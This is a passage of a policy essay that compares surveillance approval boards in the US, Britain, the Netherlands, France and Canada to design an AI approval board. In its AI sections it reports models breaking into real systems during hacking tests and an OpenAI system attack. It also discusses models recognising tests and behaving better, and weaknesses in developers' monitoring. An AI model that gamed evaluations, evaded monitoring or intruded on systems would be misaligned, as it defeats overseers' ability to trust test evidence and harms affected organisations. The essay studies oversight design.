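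Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. More people than usual reviewed the first application, up to the deputy attorney general, and it included the footnote about Steele's client only because one Justice Department lawyer kept asking. Another lawyer asked the case agent directly whether Page had worked with the other agency. The agent replied that the relationship was "dated" and outside the relevant period, although the agency had told the FBI otherwise a month earlier. Everyone further up then read a file that still left out this information.

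The inspector general declined to guess whether the judges would have rejected a complete application. The Justice Department later judged at least some of the four invalid, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds 'significant lapse'*.

### How common such errors are

In the 2021 audit, auditors examined 29 applications from eight FBI offices to see whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI couldn't find the original accuracy file for four of them, and the auditors found problems in all of the other 25. After its own review, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the applications, including four errors it rated as material. In one of those four, the FBI had reported that a target expressed support for an organisation, but not that he had said so to provoke the police. The FBI also checked its records for more than 7,000 applications and found at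 least 183 accuracy files missing or incomplete.

The department concluded that none of the 209 errors undermined the court's decisions. That is somewhat reassuring, since most of them were wrong dates and loose paraphrases. But the department was judging its own work, and the auditors had compared the statements in each application only with the documents in its accuracy file. They didn't search for relevant facts that the FBI had left out, though such omissions were the most damaging faults in the Page applications. So nobody knows how many other applications had omissions as serious as those.

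An AI board that asked a company to document every claim in its safety case would also miss any unfavorable results the company left out. The board should also require a list of the results that count against approval, signed by someone who would lose their job for omitting one.

### False evidence and withheld documents in Britain

MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, gave the High Court false evidence about one of its informants. In 2022 the government asked the court to stop the BBC from identifying the man, now known as Agent X, who the BBC said had abused his girlfriend. MI5 told the court that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. But an MI5 officer had told a BBC reporter that X was an informant while trying to talk him out of a story, and the reporter had a recording that proved it. In July 2025 the High Court ruled that it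 could not rely on the inquiries into how the false evidence came to be given and called for another. IPCO, which had already been investigating MI5's handling of the agent, promised to report further.

The judges learned the truth because the BBC was in court with its own evidence. An approval board that follows a one-sided procedure has no other party present to offer contrary evidence.

IPCO has had trouble getting documents even when it knew they existed. In November 2023 its inspectors saw that some Foreign Office applications referred to papers IPCO had never been shown. The applications were for authorisations under the Intelligence Services Act, which can cover acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the foreign secretary refused to hand over the papers, saying they were outside IPCO's remit, and offered a summary of his conclusions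 instead. No public authority had refused IPCO a document before. Sir Brian Leveson, the head of IPCO, asked the next foreign secretary to reconsider and made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure. IPCO received the papers in September, ten months after the inspection.

The Foreign Office could delay because the inspectors were checking authorisations it already had. A board that approves requests in advance is better placed, since it can leave a request undecided until the papers arrive. It also needs the right to decide for itself what is relevant. IPCO used that right against MI5 in another dispute. When Britain asks an American company for a suspect's stored messages, the company may send several years' worth, so the degree of intrusion depends heavily on the period covered. MI5 proposed that IPCO look at these periods during inspections. IPCO instead required every agency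 to state the period whenever the judges review a decision to target somebody.

### A refusal based on wrong facts

Poor information can also lead a board to refuse a sound request. The TIB refused one operation, finding it disproportionate and too broadly targeted. The defence minister appealed and corrected the board's mistake about the facts. The Council of State annulled the refusal on 9 May 2025 because neither finding was justified on the corrected facts.

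The mistake came to light because the minister knew about the refusal and could appeal it. If the TIB had wrongly approved an operation because of a similar misunderstanding, the service would have had no reason to complain and the target would not have known. A board that hears only about its mistaken refusals may gradually become too lenient. In the Netherlands, the temporary law that allows appeals covered only 70 of the 4,615 requests in 2025, so even mistaken refusals may go uncorrected.

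Before refusing a request, the board could send the applicant a short statement of the facts it is relying on and ask whether any are wrong. This would take little effort and prevent many of these errors. The TIB already asks questions when a request is unclear, but in this case it apparently thought it had understood the request.

### Questions, opponents and advisers

Asking for more information is the most common remedy. The American court's timetable allows for this. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government must normally submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision, and may revise or withdraw the draft after hearing the judge's concerns. In the Netherlands, the service can correct a refused request and submit it again. The TIB classed as avoidable more than a quarter of its 2025 refusals to the civilian service and about 15 per cent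 of those to the military service. Typically the service had left out information, such as a safeguard or another user of the targeted device.

Questions work well when a reader can see that information is missing. They did not help Carter Page, because the agent was asked the right question and answered it incorrectly.

The American court can also appoint an amicus, an independent lawyer or expert who gives it a view other than the government's. It must do so when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024. The court received 352 applications that year, excluding those under its largest surveillance programme, the number of which is secret. Even if each appointment had concerned a different one of the 352, about 98 per cent of them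 would have had no amicus.

In April 2024 Congress extended the duty to appoint an amicus to the court's reviews of that programme's rules. Under the programme, the government collects foreigners' communications from American companies. The court can decline to appoint one if this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay, but it did not use either exception in 2024. Putting an opponent into the cases that affect the most people seems the right priority. The change doesn't help with an ordinary application like Page's, which involved familiar law but contained factual errors.

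Sweden brings in an opponent much more often. The intelligence court's privacy representative, a judge or lawyer whose job is to challenge the application, attends its hearings except in very urgent cases. According to the European Court of Human Rights' 2021 ruling on the Swedish system, the representative can read all the papers and address the court, and doesn't act for any particular target. But the agency prepares the file, and the representative can't question the person whose messages the agency wants.

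Britain's commissioners have a Technology Advisory Panel, which advises on how changing technology affects surveillance powers and how to use those powers less intrusively. It can explain to a judge what a hacking tool is likely to do. Its job isn't to argue against each warrant, and an expert may know how a tool works in general without knowing what happened when the agency last used it.

The omissions in the Page case came out when people from outside the FBI searched its records. The inspector general's staff reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. A board could not investigate every request that thoroughly, but it could send someone to investigate a few chosen at random. Applicants would then have to prepare every file knowing it might be checked.

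### What an AI developer knows

An AI company usually controls more of the evidence than the FBI did. It holds the model, designs most of the tests and keeps the logs. Outside testers can try out a finished model, but they can't see what the model did during training or inside the company unless the company agrees.

The company may also be unaware of incidents that the board should hear about. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481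 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Claude itself did much of this work, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a board that had asked in July for every such incident would have received an honest answer that left one out.

METR staff reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"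 and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The reviewers had read an internal version of the report. It contained examples, withheld from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a sensible reason to withhold details of these weaknesses, because a future model might learn about them from its training data. But anyone who relied on the public version would have come away with too favourable a view. A board therefore needs the full version, and members or staff who are allowed to read it.

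This fairly light review relied solely on the internal report, much as a judge relies on an FBI application. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for a second review, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw extensive internal data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said that the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post, quotes METR as saying the redactions covered some of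 the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

METR has a rule that allows it to tell readers whether a company used its right to redact and whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. It made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A board could require the same statement from any assessor whose report is in an applicant's file.

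### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the terms OpenAI announced in November for four "embedded assessors" are narrower.

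| Company and assessor | What the assessor may see | Which staff it may talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Staff may share nearly all other information |
| OpenAI: METR | "Agreed access", with a narrower scope than METR had proposed | Not specified |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Internal material for four months, minus what OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after OpenAI has been told |
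| OpenAI: Transluce | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined | Not specified |

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but can require it to redact information in a few categories fixed in advance. OpenAI's assessors can publish after the company has removed confidential information. Most of the information here about OpenAI's terms comes from Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

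The rules on talking to staff may matter most. A company chooses which documents go into a file, and an assessor can't ask for a test result she has never heard of, but an engineer can tell her about it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

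Employees also need to feel safe talking to assessors. OpenAI has fired three people who worked on safety, one of whom had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise. The reports don't establish why OpenAI fired them, but other employees may still hesitate to speak to an assessor. A board could protect them by taking evidence in private and treating retaliation as grounds for refusing approval.

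Good access is of little use if reviewers don't have time to examine what they are given. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed important details or was wrong.

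Neither company has given its assessors the power to stop a release. The assessors could still do much of a board's investigating, as long as they report to the board and the company can't end their contract after a bad report.

### Models that recognise a test

The FBI knew about Page's work for the other agency, so an honest agent could have told the court. With an AI model, the board may need to know something that nobody has discovered, because some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

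Suppose a board thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, where a dangerous model would do serious harm in one realistic task out of 100. The developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harm. If the model can't tell tests from real work, this is strong evidence that it isn't dangerous, because a dangerous model would pass all 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004).

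Now let *h* be the chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test and behave well throughout. If *p* is the board's initial suspicion, then its suspicion after 1,000 clean tests should be about

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10 per cent and *h* at 50 per cent, the answer is about 5 per cent. The clean results have only halved the board's suspicion, and another million tests of the same kind would barely reduce it further. Those tests would still make the file look much stronger, and could do so without adding any false statements.

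The board should therefore ask about *h* as well as the score. The developer could report how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did. This would miss cases where the model recognised the test but didn't write that down. A model is less likely to suspect a test during ordinary use, but before a release, logs of such use come only from inside the company and perhaps from a few early customers.

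Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. A setup error had connected it to the internet, so the systems it broke into belonged to real organisations.

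## How fast a board can decide

A board that asks for missing evidence has to wait for the answer, and some applicants can't wait long. The surveillance boards handle this with deadlines and special procedures for urgent cases.

### Deadlines and actual speeds

France has the shortest deadlines. Under its Internal Security Code, a judge handling a request alone has 24 hours to advise the prime minister, and a panel has 72 hours. If the commission misses the deadline, the law treats its advice as given and the prime minister can go ahead. A slow commission therefore can't delay the services, but the prime minister can approve a request that no one on the commission has read.

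The TIB has to wait for answers to its questions, so the 4 per cent of requests it doesn't settle within a week probably include many of those it examines most closely.

The American court requires at least a week's notice of an application, and the judge can take longer.

Canada's intelligence commissioner has 30 days to decide unless he and the minister agree on a different limit, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Decisions* (2025). He appears to use most of that time. Three of his published decisions concern cybersecurity work by the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic spying agency. One took 25 days, from 19 April to 14 May (Intelligence Commissioner, 2024), and another took 26 (Intelligence Commissioner, 2025). The third took 51 days, because the previous authorisation still had weeks to run and the commissioner had agreed a later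 date with the minister. All three mostly continued work that the office had approved before.

The 30-day window for American frontier models is about as long as Canada's Intelligence Commissioner takes to make a routine decision. But the commissioner, who works part-time, made only 14 decisions in 2025. That was a record for the office, and all 14 met the legal deadline, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

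### Acting first and asking afterwards

Suppose a Dutch intelligence service learns on Monday that a hacking group will abandon a server on Tuesday, and it wants to copy the server first. The minister can consent by phone, and the service can start at once. The service must then send a written request without delay, first to the minister and then to the TIB, which reviews the minister's consent while the operation is running.

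The TIB also checks whether the case was urgent. It counts the days from when the service knew it needed the power to when it had to use it. If more than seven days passed, the TIB will normally rule that the service should have used the ordinary procedure, because a service can't make a case urgent by waiting.

In Britain, a judge has until the third working day to approve or refuse an urgent authorisation under *Bulk personal dataset authorisations*, a part of the surveillance law that covers large files of personal data. The same limit applies to urgent hacking and interception warrants.

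| Country | Who can start | When the board decides | If the board refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The minister, orally | After a written request, which must follow without delay | The service may have to destroy what it collected |
| Britain | The minister or police chief responsible for the warrant | By the third working day | The warrant ends, and the judge can order the service to destroy the material |
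| United States | The attorney general, after telling a judge | After an application, due within seven days | The government can't use the material as evidence |
| Sweden | The FRA, the agency that does the interception | Promptly, once the agency has told the court | The court cancels or changes the permit |
| Canada, for CSE emergencies | The defence minister | It doesn't have to approve; the authorisation lasts up to five days | Does not apply; a separate body reviews the case later |

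Sweden's rule is the riskiest of these for AI, because the applicant decides for itself that it can't wait. Canada's emergency rule exists partly because the country has only one commissioner. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the rule was a precaution in case the post was vacant or the commissioner was unavailable. A board with several members on a duty rota would hardly need such a rule.

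Dutch ministers used the urgent route for 2.9 per cent of requests in 2025, down from 4.8 per cent in 2024 and 5.7 per cent in 2023. The TIB found that they had used it wrongly in four cases, compared with 14 the year before. In July 2024 the TIB and the CTIVD, which checks operations afterwards, had called in writing for urgent requests to be submitted faster, and that attention may also have discouraged misuse. The TIB only recorded the breach in those four cases, so penalties can't explain the improvement.

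Urgent warrants are more common in Britain. IPCO counted 264 urgent warrants among the 3,058 interception warrants approved in 2024 (9 per cent) and 565 among the 3,028 hacking warrants (19 per cent). These shares don't show misuse, because British police use the same powers and can't wait for a judge in cases such as kidnappings.

The evidence of misuse is clearer for requests for communications data, which IPCO's staff decide. Applicants grade the urgency of their own requests. The staff aim to decide the most urgent within six working hours, the next grade by the end of the following working day and the rest within six working days. By April 2024 a quarter of requests carried the most urgent grade, more than double the share in 2019. Inspectors found that some public authorities were misusing that grade, and routine requests took longer as a result. IPCO raised the problem with the police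 and other users, and the share fell to 18 per cent by November.

The Dutch seven-day rule would work well for AI. A company that wants to release a model by morning because a rival is about to launch would fail the rule's test, since it has known for weeks that it would need approval. An intelligence service that found a way into a hostile network only that afternoon would pass.

The Dutch remedy is to destroy what was collected, but nothing comparable can undo a cyberattack on a power station or the publication of a model's weights. An urgent route for AI should therefore cover only steps that the applicant can reverse.

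Canada's Intelligence Commissioner has found a better way to save time, by approving work before he writes his reasons. He did this in 2024, when the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) wanted to help organisations outside the federal government whose computer systems were under threat or, in some cases, already hacked. He explains in his *Reasons of Decision* that he didn't want the writing to delay the work. He called this a "novel approach" in the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2024-2025 Departmental Results Report*, and he did it again in 2025.

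This keeps approval ahead of the action, so nothing has to be destroyed if the answer is no. But people often notice a weak argument only when they try to write it down. In his later reasons, the commissioner wrote that he couldn't tell how two categories of safeguard in the minister's case differed. He still found the minister's conclusions reasonable, but even if his doubt had been more serious, CSE would already have had its approval.

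### How long a member has for each request

IPCO's figures for 2024 list about 7,900 matters that the judges considered. In October of that year IPCO cut the number of judges from 15 to 13, and each judge's commitment from 90 days a year to 80. Thirteen judges at 80 days make 1,040 working days:

7,900 / 1,040 ≈ 7.6 matters a day

In an eight-hour day, that leaves about an hour for each one. If the judges spent a quarter of their days on inspections and other duties, they would have about 47 minutes for each.

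This estimate is rough. For most of 2024 the judges had the older, larger allowance of 1,350 days, which works out at fewer than six matters a day. The total also includes 658 authorisations for informants and undercover officers to commit crimes. The judges are told about these authorisations but don't approve them. The total omits some other work, such as approving long undercover deployments. Lawyers and other staff help with the files. A renewal may take ten minutes, while a new kind of hacking operation may take a day.

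An experienced judge can probably compare a clear argument with a legal test in an hour, but that isn't enough time to discover omissions like those in the Carter Page applications. She has to rely on the file, so the honesty of the people who wrote it matters more than her skill.

Dutch members have less time. If each of the three reads all of the nearly 100 weekly requests in a 40-hour week, they have about 24 minutes per request. This is more manageable than it sounds because many requests are three-monthly renewals of operations the members already know.

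France's commission, the CNCTR, received 95,000 requests in 2023, according to its *8e Rapport d'activité 2023*. If its four judges shared these equally over 250 working days, each would have 95 a day, or about five minutes per request. The commission had 22 staff in 2025 (CNCTR, 2025), who presumably do much of the reading, and many requests are probably simple. Over ten years the commission received 835,744 requests and held 1,605 sittings, or more than 500 requests per sitting, so the full commission can't have examined more than a small fraction of them.

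American judges have a much lighter load from this work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), the court's eleven judges shared 257 proposed applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025, or about 23 each.

A board that reviews model releases could work at the Canadian or American pace, because few companies build frontier models. A board that reviews individual AI actions could easily get as many requests as the French one. The same members can't do both jobs well unless somebody sets aside part of their time for the larger cases.

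### Why a busy board slows down

Requests arrive unevenly, and a board with no spare time can't catch up after a bad morning. A standard formula from the theory of queues shows how much this matters. If *s* is the average time a case takes and *ρ* is the share of the board's capacity in use, then the average time from a request's arrival to its decision is

*T* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*)

Suppose an AI board has one panel that spends an average of 30 minutes on each case, so it can decide 16 cases in an eight-hour day. If 12 requests arrive each day, the panel uses 75% of its capacity, and a request takes an average of two working hours, including the wait. If requests increase by 25%, to 15 a day, the panel uses about 94% of its capacity and the average time quadruples to eight hours.

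In this model, about one request in 20 takes more than three times the average. At 15 requests a day, that means more than three working days.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that case lengths vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the panel takes cases in order. Real requests may come in bursts, for example when several companies finish models in the same month, which would make delays longer. If most cases took nearly the same time, delays would be shorter.

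On a busy board, reading each request more closely can greatly delay decisions. If the panel with 12 requests a day spent 36 minutes on each instead of 30, the average time to a decision would triple, from two hours to six. A chair who wants faster decisions can get them by spending a few minutes less on every request, and nobody outside the board would see that requests were getting less attention.

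Adding members is a better solution. With a second panel sharing the same queue, 15 requests a day would take about 38 minutes each instead of eight hours, although each panel would be idle more than half the time. That idle time lets the board answer an urgent request quickly without reviewing it less thoroughly, though a finance ministry will see it as waste.

Letting urgent cases go first shifts the delay to the other cases. Suppose the single panel with 15 requests a day interrupts its work whenever an urgent one arrives. If a quarter of requests are urgent, as in Britain's communications data system in April 2024, those take about 39 minutes on average and the others about ten and a half hours. Every applicant then has a reason to call its request urgent, and once they all do, requests again take eight hours on average.

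### What hurry and fatigue do to reviewers

No study seems to have tested how workload affects the members of a surveillance board. The closest evidence comes from patent examiners, who also approve or refuse written applications. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed American examiners through promotions that cut their time for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly for earlier inventions and granted more patents. The extra patents were of below-average quality.

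This pattern is worrying for a board because it is what one would expect if hurried reviewers stopped catching bad requests. Promotion also changes an examiner's experience and pay, but it is hard to see why either would make her search less.

Judges seem to react to overload in a similar way. In *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), Bert Huang studied two American appeals courts that had a sudden surge in immigration cases. The courts began to overturn fewer lower-court decisions in civil cases unrelated to immigration. The judges apparently saved time by deferring to whoever had decided first, which on a British warrant would be the minister.

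The evidence on tiredness is weaker. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, looked at 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. Prisoners won about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and their chances recovered after the judges had eaten. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, showed that judges could produce much of the same pattern by not starting long cases just before a break, since favourable rulings took longer.

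A smaller time-of-day effect in medicine is more believable. Neprash and Barnett (2019) found that American doctors prescribed opioids to 4.0 per cent of patients with a new painful condition early in the day and 5.3 per cent late in the day. One possible reason is that prescribing is often quicker than explaining why the patient shouldn't have the drug.

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires a judge to give written reasons only for refusing a hacking warrant, which makes approval the easier choice at the end of a long day. The Pentagon's rule on anti-drone systems also makes approval easier. Canada's commissioner has to write reasons whether approving or refusing. An AI board could also compare its approval rates on quiet and busy days, which would take almost no effort and might reveal a problem early.

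### Three routes for an AI board

A single queue would suit an AI board poorly, because the requests it receives would differ so much in urgency and difficulty. One possible design has three routes, with suggested time limits based loosely on the French, British and Canadian ones.

| Route | Who decides | Time limit | What it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | One duty member, with a technical adviser on call | Two hours | Reversible steps, for up to three working days |
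| Ordinary | Three members, at least one of them technical | Two working days | Uses similar to ones the board has approved before |
| New | The full board, with outside experts | 30 days | New kinds of use, and releases of frontier models |

The duty member should have the least power because she has the least time and nobody to correct her. She would approve the action before it starts, as in Canada's fast decisions, and could write her reasons the next day. The approval would lapse after three working days unless the ordinary panel confirmed it. For the cyber operation planned for tonight, she might let the AI system enter the network and look around, but not change or disable anything.

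The board's staff should choose the route, because Britain's experience shows the problem with letting applicants grade their own requests. If the staff find that an applicant has exaggerated the urgency, the request could go to the back of the ordinary queue. Any member should also be able to send a request to a slower route. Applicants will try to describe a new use as a small variation on an old one, and the technical member of the ordinary panel is most likely to notice.

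The full board would need most of the members' time. If three members each spend 30 minutes on every ordinary request, 12 requests a day take 90 member-hours in a five-day week. A single new request takes 144 member-hours if a full board of nine spends two eight-hour days on it. If members handle both kinds of work as they come in, the ordinary queue will grow or members will rush the new request. Fixed days for the full board would prevent this, with some members staying on the ordinary panel.

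Under this design, the applicant would sometimes lose an opportunity. A service might discover a new and irreversible way to stop an attack already under way, but the duty member could approve only holding measures, such as disconnecting the threatened machines. Some governments will find that unacceptable and want a minister to be able to override the board. If so, the override should expire within days and go to the full board afterwards, because otherwise it would become the normal route for anything difficult.

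### Actions that take seconds

None of the three routes can review the individual steps of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself. An agent that takes one step every five seconds takes 5,760 steps in an eight-hour day, while the panel in the earlier example can decide 16 cases. Reviewing every step would require 360 such panels, and each step would still have to wait half an hour for a decision. A member who spent only ten seconds on each step would get through half of them in a day.

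Software could sort an agent's steps and show a person only the suspicious ones. But she would not see anything the software missed, and the agent would have to pause while she read. Even a two-minute pause may be too long when the agent is defending a network against another fast-moving system.

People can still decide at a few chosen points. For example, the board could require the agent to stop before it uses a machine that isn't on a permitted list, or before it deletes anything. If the agent stopped twice a day, a duty member could handle the decisions. The board would have to approve the agent's other actions in advance, as a whole class.

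## What approval rates show

People who suspect a board of rubber-stamping usually cite its approval rate, which depends heavily on what counts as a request. The American surveillance court's figures for 2025 are an example.

### One court counted two ways

The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that it had filed 254 final applications for wiretaps and searches that year. The court approved surveillance in all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance, and changed the government's proposed order in only eight. The courts' administrators instead counted proposed applications, of which there were 257. By their count, the court granted 157 as proposed and changed or refused the other 100, or 39 per cent. It modified 82, refused 15 in part and refused three outright.

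Both counts are correct. The government first sends the court a draft. A staff lawyer analyzes it, the judge on duty forms a preliminary view, and the lawyer passes this on to the government, which can add information, change the request or drop it. The government files a final application only after this. If a draft asks for 90 days of surveillance and the judge thinks 60 would be enough, the government can file a final application for 60 days, which the judge signs. The Justice Department counts this as an approval without changes, while the courts' office counts it as a modified order.

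The department also seems to count partial refusals as approvals. Its figure includes every application in which the court approved some collection, so an application would count as approved even if the judge rejected half the phones on its list.

Figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts give a better idea of how much the judges did, because most of the disagreement happens over drafts. But they mix large changes with small ones. The office counts an order as modified if the judge shortened the surveillance, changed the description of a target or tightened the rules for handling data, but also if the judge only added a duty to report back. The figures leave out cases where the judge's questions led the government to add evidence to its application but the order stayed the same.

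James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, said the court usually modifies about a fifth of applications (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). In 2024 it changed or partly refused about 26 per cent of the wiretap and search applications it decided, and refused none outright. The share it changed or partly refused rose to 39 per cent in 2025, which could mean that the judges had become stricter or that the draft applications had become worse.

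### Comparing countries

| Board and year | What counts as a request | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | A proposed application, which can cover several people and places | 3 of 257 outright (1.2%) and 15 in part (5.8%) |
| Britain, 2024 | A warrant or similar matter that a judge can refuse | 13 of about 7,200 (0.2%) |
| Netherlands, 2025 | A minister's consent, which can cover several powers | 206 of 4,615 at first (4.5%); 60 after revision (1.3%) |
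| France, 2025 | A request to use a surveillance technique | 447 unfavourable opinions (0.4%) |

The last column can't be used to rank the boards, because a single request covers more in some countries than in others. In France the CNCTR received an average of about 84,000 requests a year over its first decade, while the services watched an average of 22,571 people a year, or nearly four requests per person. In the United States the 250 surveillance applications of 2025 covered between 500 and 999 targets, or two to four people per application. A judge's objection to one technique against one person is therefore recorded as an unfavourable opinion in France, but would probably count only as a partial refusal in the United States.

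The British refusal rate depends on which requests are counted. The 13 refusals would be only 0.004 per cent of the 363,656 warrants and authorisations that IPCO says British authorities issued in 2024, but most of those were authorisations for communications data, which the judges don't decide. The 0.2 per cent figure also averages very different kinds of request. The judges refused one of 3,059 interception warrants and eight of 3,036 hacking warrants, but three of the 144 requests to keep material covered by lawyer-client privilege.

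British judges also sent 93 cases back for clarification, and approved most of them after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request. The Dutch TIB also asks questions, but it refuses many faulty requests and lets the service submit a corrected version. If the British judges had refused all 93 at first, their initial refusal rate would have been at most 1.5 per cent.

The share of requests still refused after revision is a fairer comparison, and on that measure the TIB refused about seven times as large a share as the British judges. The TIB says that in the remaining 60 cases, roughly one a week, it found a service's proposed use of a power unlawful even after changes. Some involved people or companies that posed no threat themselves, and others were early steps towards a position that a service hoped to use later. The difference may arise because the Dutch board is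 stricter or because the Dutch services ask for more.

Canada's commissioner made only 14 decisions in 2025, so a single refusal would have moved the approval rate by seven percentage points. A board that reviews frontier models would also make so few decisions that its approval rate would be almost uninformative for years.

A board that approves or rejects individual AI actions would receive enough requests for its approval rate to be meaningful, but it should count each request from the first draft. Otherwise an applicant could raise the rate by withdrawing every request that was about to be rejected. For each kind of action, the board could record the original request, the version it approved and the changes between them.

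### Do applicants drop their weak requests?

Between 1979 and 2012 the American court received 33,900 requests and refused 11, an approval rate of 99.97 per cent. The law professor Laura Donohue told the Senate that this rate raised a serious question about whether the court was performing its intended function. Another scholar, Theodore Ruger, wrote that the government did not succeed as often in any other American court.

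Clarke argued in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) that the court's approval rate was misleading because the court doesn't see a random sample of the wiretaps the government might want. Preparing an application takes time, and losing one is embarrassing for lawyers who will face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, those lawyers also know what the judges will accept. They therefore have little reason to submit a request that will fail.

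If this is right, other courts that hear only the applicant should also approve nearly everything, and they do. American courts approved 99.93 per cent of 50,419 ordinary police wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008 they approved 760 of 763 requests to search a place without telling the owner until later. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, thought its approval rate was high because the legal standard was low. Clarke used the same comparison to argue against this. Police who want to delay telling the owner have to meet an additional test, yet courts approve their requests just as often.

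The cost of applying can't explain such high rates by itself. Suppose a request costs *C* to prepare, including the embarrassment of losing, and is worth *V* if the judge approves it. Sending it makes sense whenever the chance of approval is greater than

*C* / *V*

If a wiretap is worth 20 times the cost of the application, the government should apply even when it has a 6 per cent chance of success, and many requests would then fail. Clarke recognises that this does not happen because the judge gives a preliminary view of the draft. The government can then repair or drop a request that would fail, so few doubtful cases reach a final decision.

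This matters for AI because a release may be worth billions to a company, while applying costs little by comparison. Companies would therefore send weak applications to a release board unless the board warned them first or a refusal harmed them. In a new board's first year, applicants would hardly have had time to learn its standard and what to leave out. If an AI board refused nothing and changed nothing in that year, it should worry people more than the American court's figures do.

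Clarke's argument explains why a strict court would approve nearly everything, but a lax court would too, because its judges would sign whatever the government sent. The similar rate for police wiretaps doesn't show that the court is strict, since the judges who approve those may also be rubber-stamping. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible and concludes that critics should look at what the court approves instead of how often.

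### Why the refusal rate can't decide it

A board's refusal rate is *r* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*, where *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *d* is the chance that the board refuses a bad request and *f* is the chance that it refuses a sound one. An outsider who knows only *r* cannot work out the other three values, so a refusal rate of 1 per cent could come from a perfect board, a very poor one or one that decides at random.

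We can't assume that *f* is zero. Dutch ministers could appeal against only three of the TIB's refusals in 2025, and the one appeal they made succeeded. One case is far too few to estimate *f*, and the minister presumably chose the refusal that looked weakest. But it shows that some refusals are mistakes, so a high refusal rate isn't proof of quality either.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. France's rate of unfavourable opinions fell from 2 per cent in 2016 to 0.4 per cent in 2025. In its report for 2023, the CNCTR attributed that year's fall to better dialogue with the services. That is plausible, because services that understand the rules send fewer bad requests. Two invented histories show different ways the same fall could happen.

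| | Bad requests | Share caught | Refusal rate | Bad requests approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
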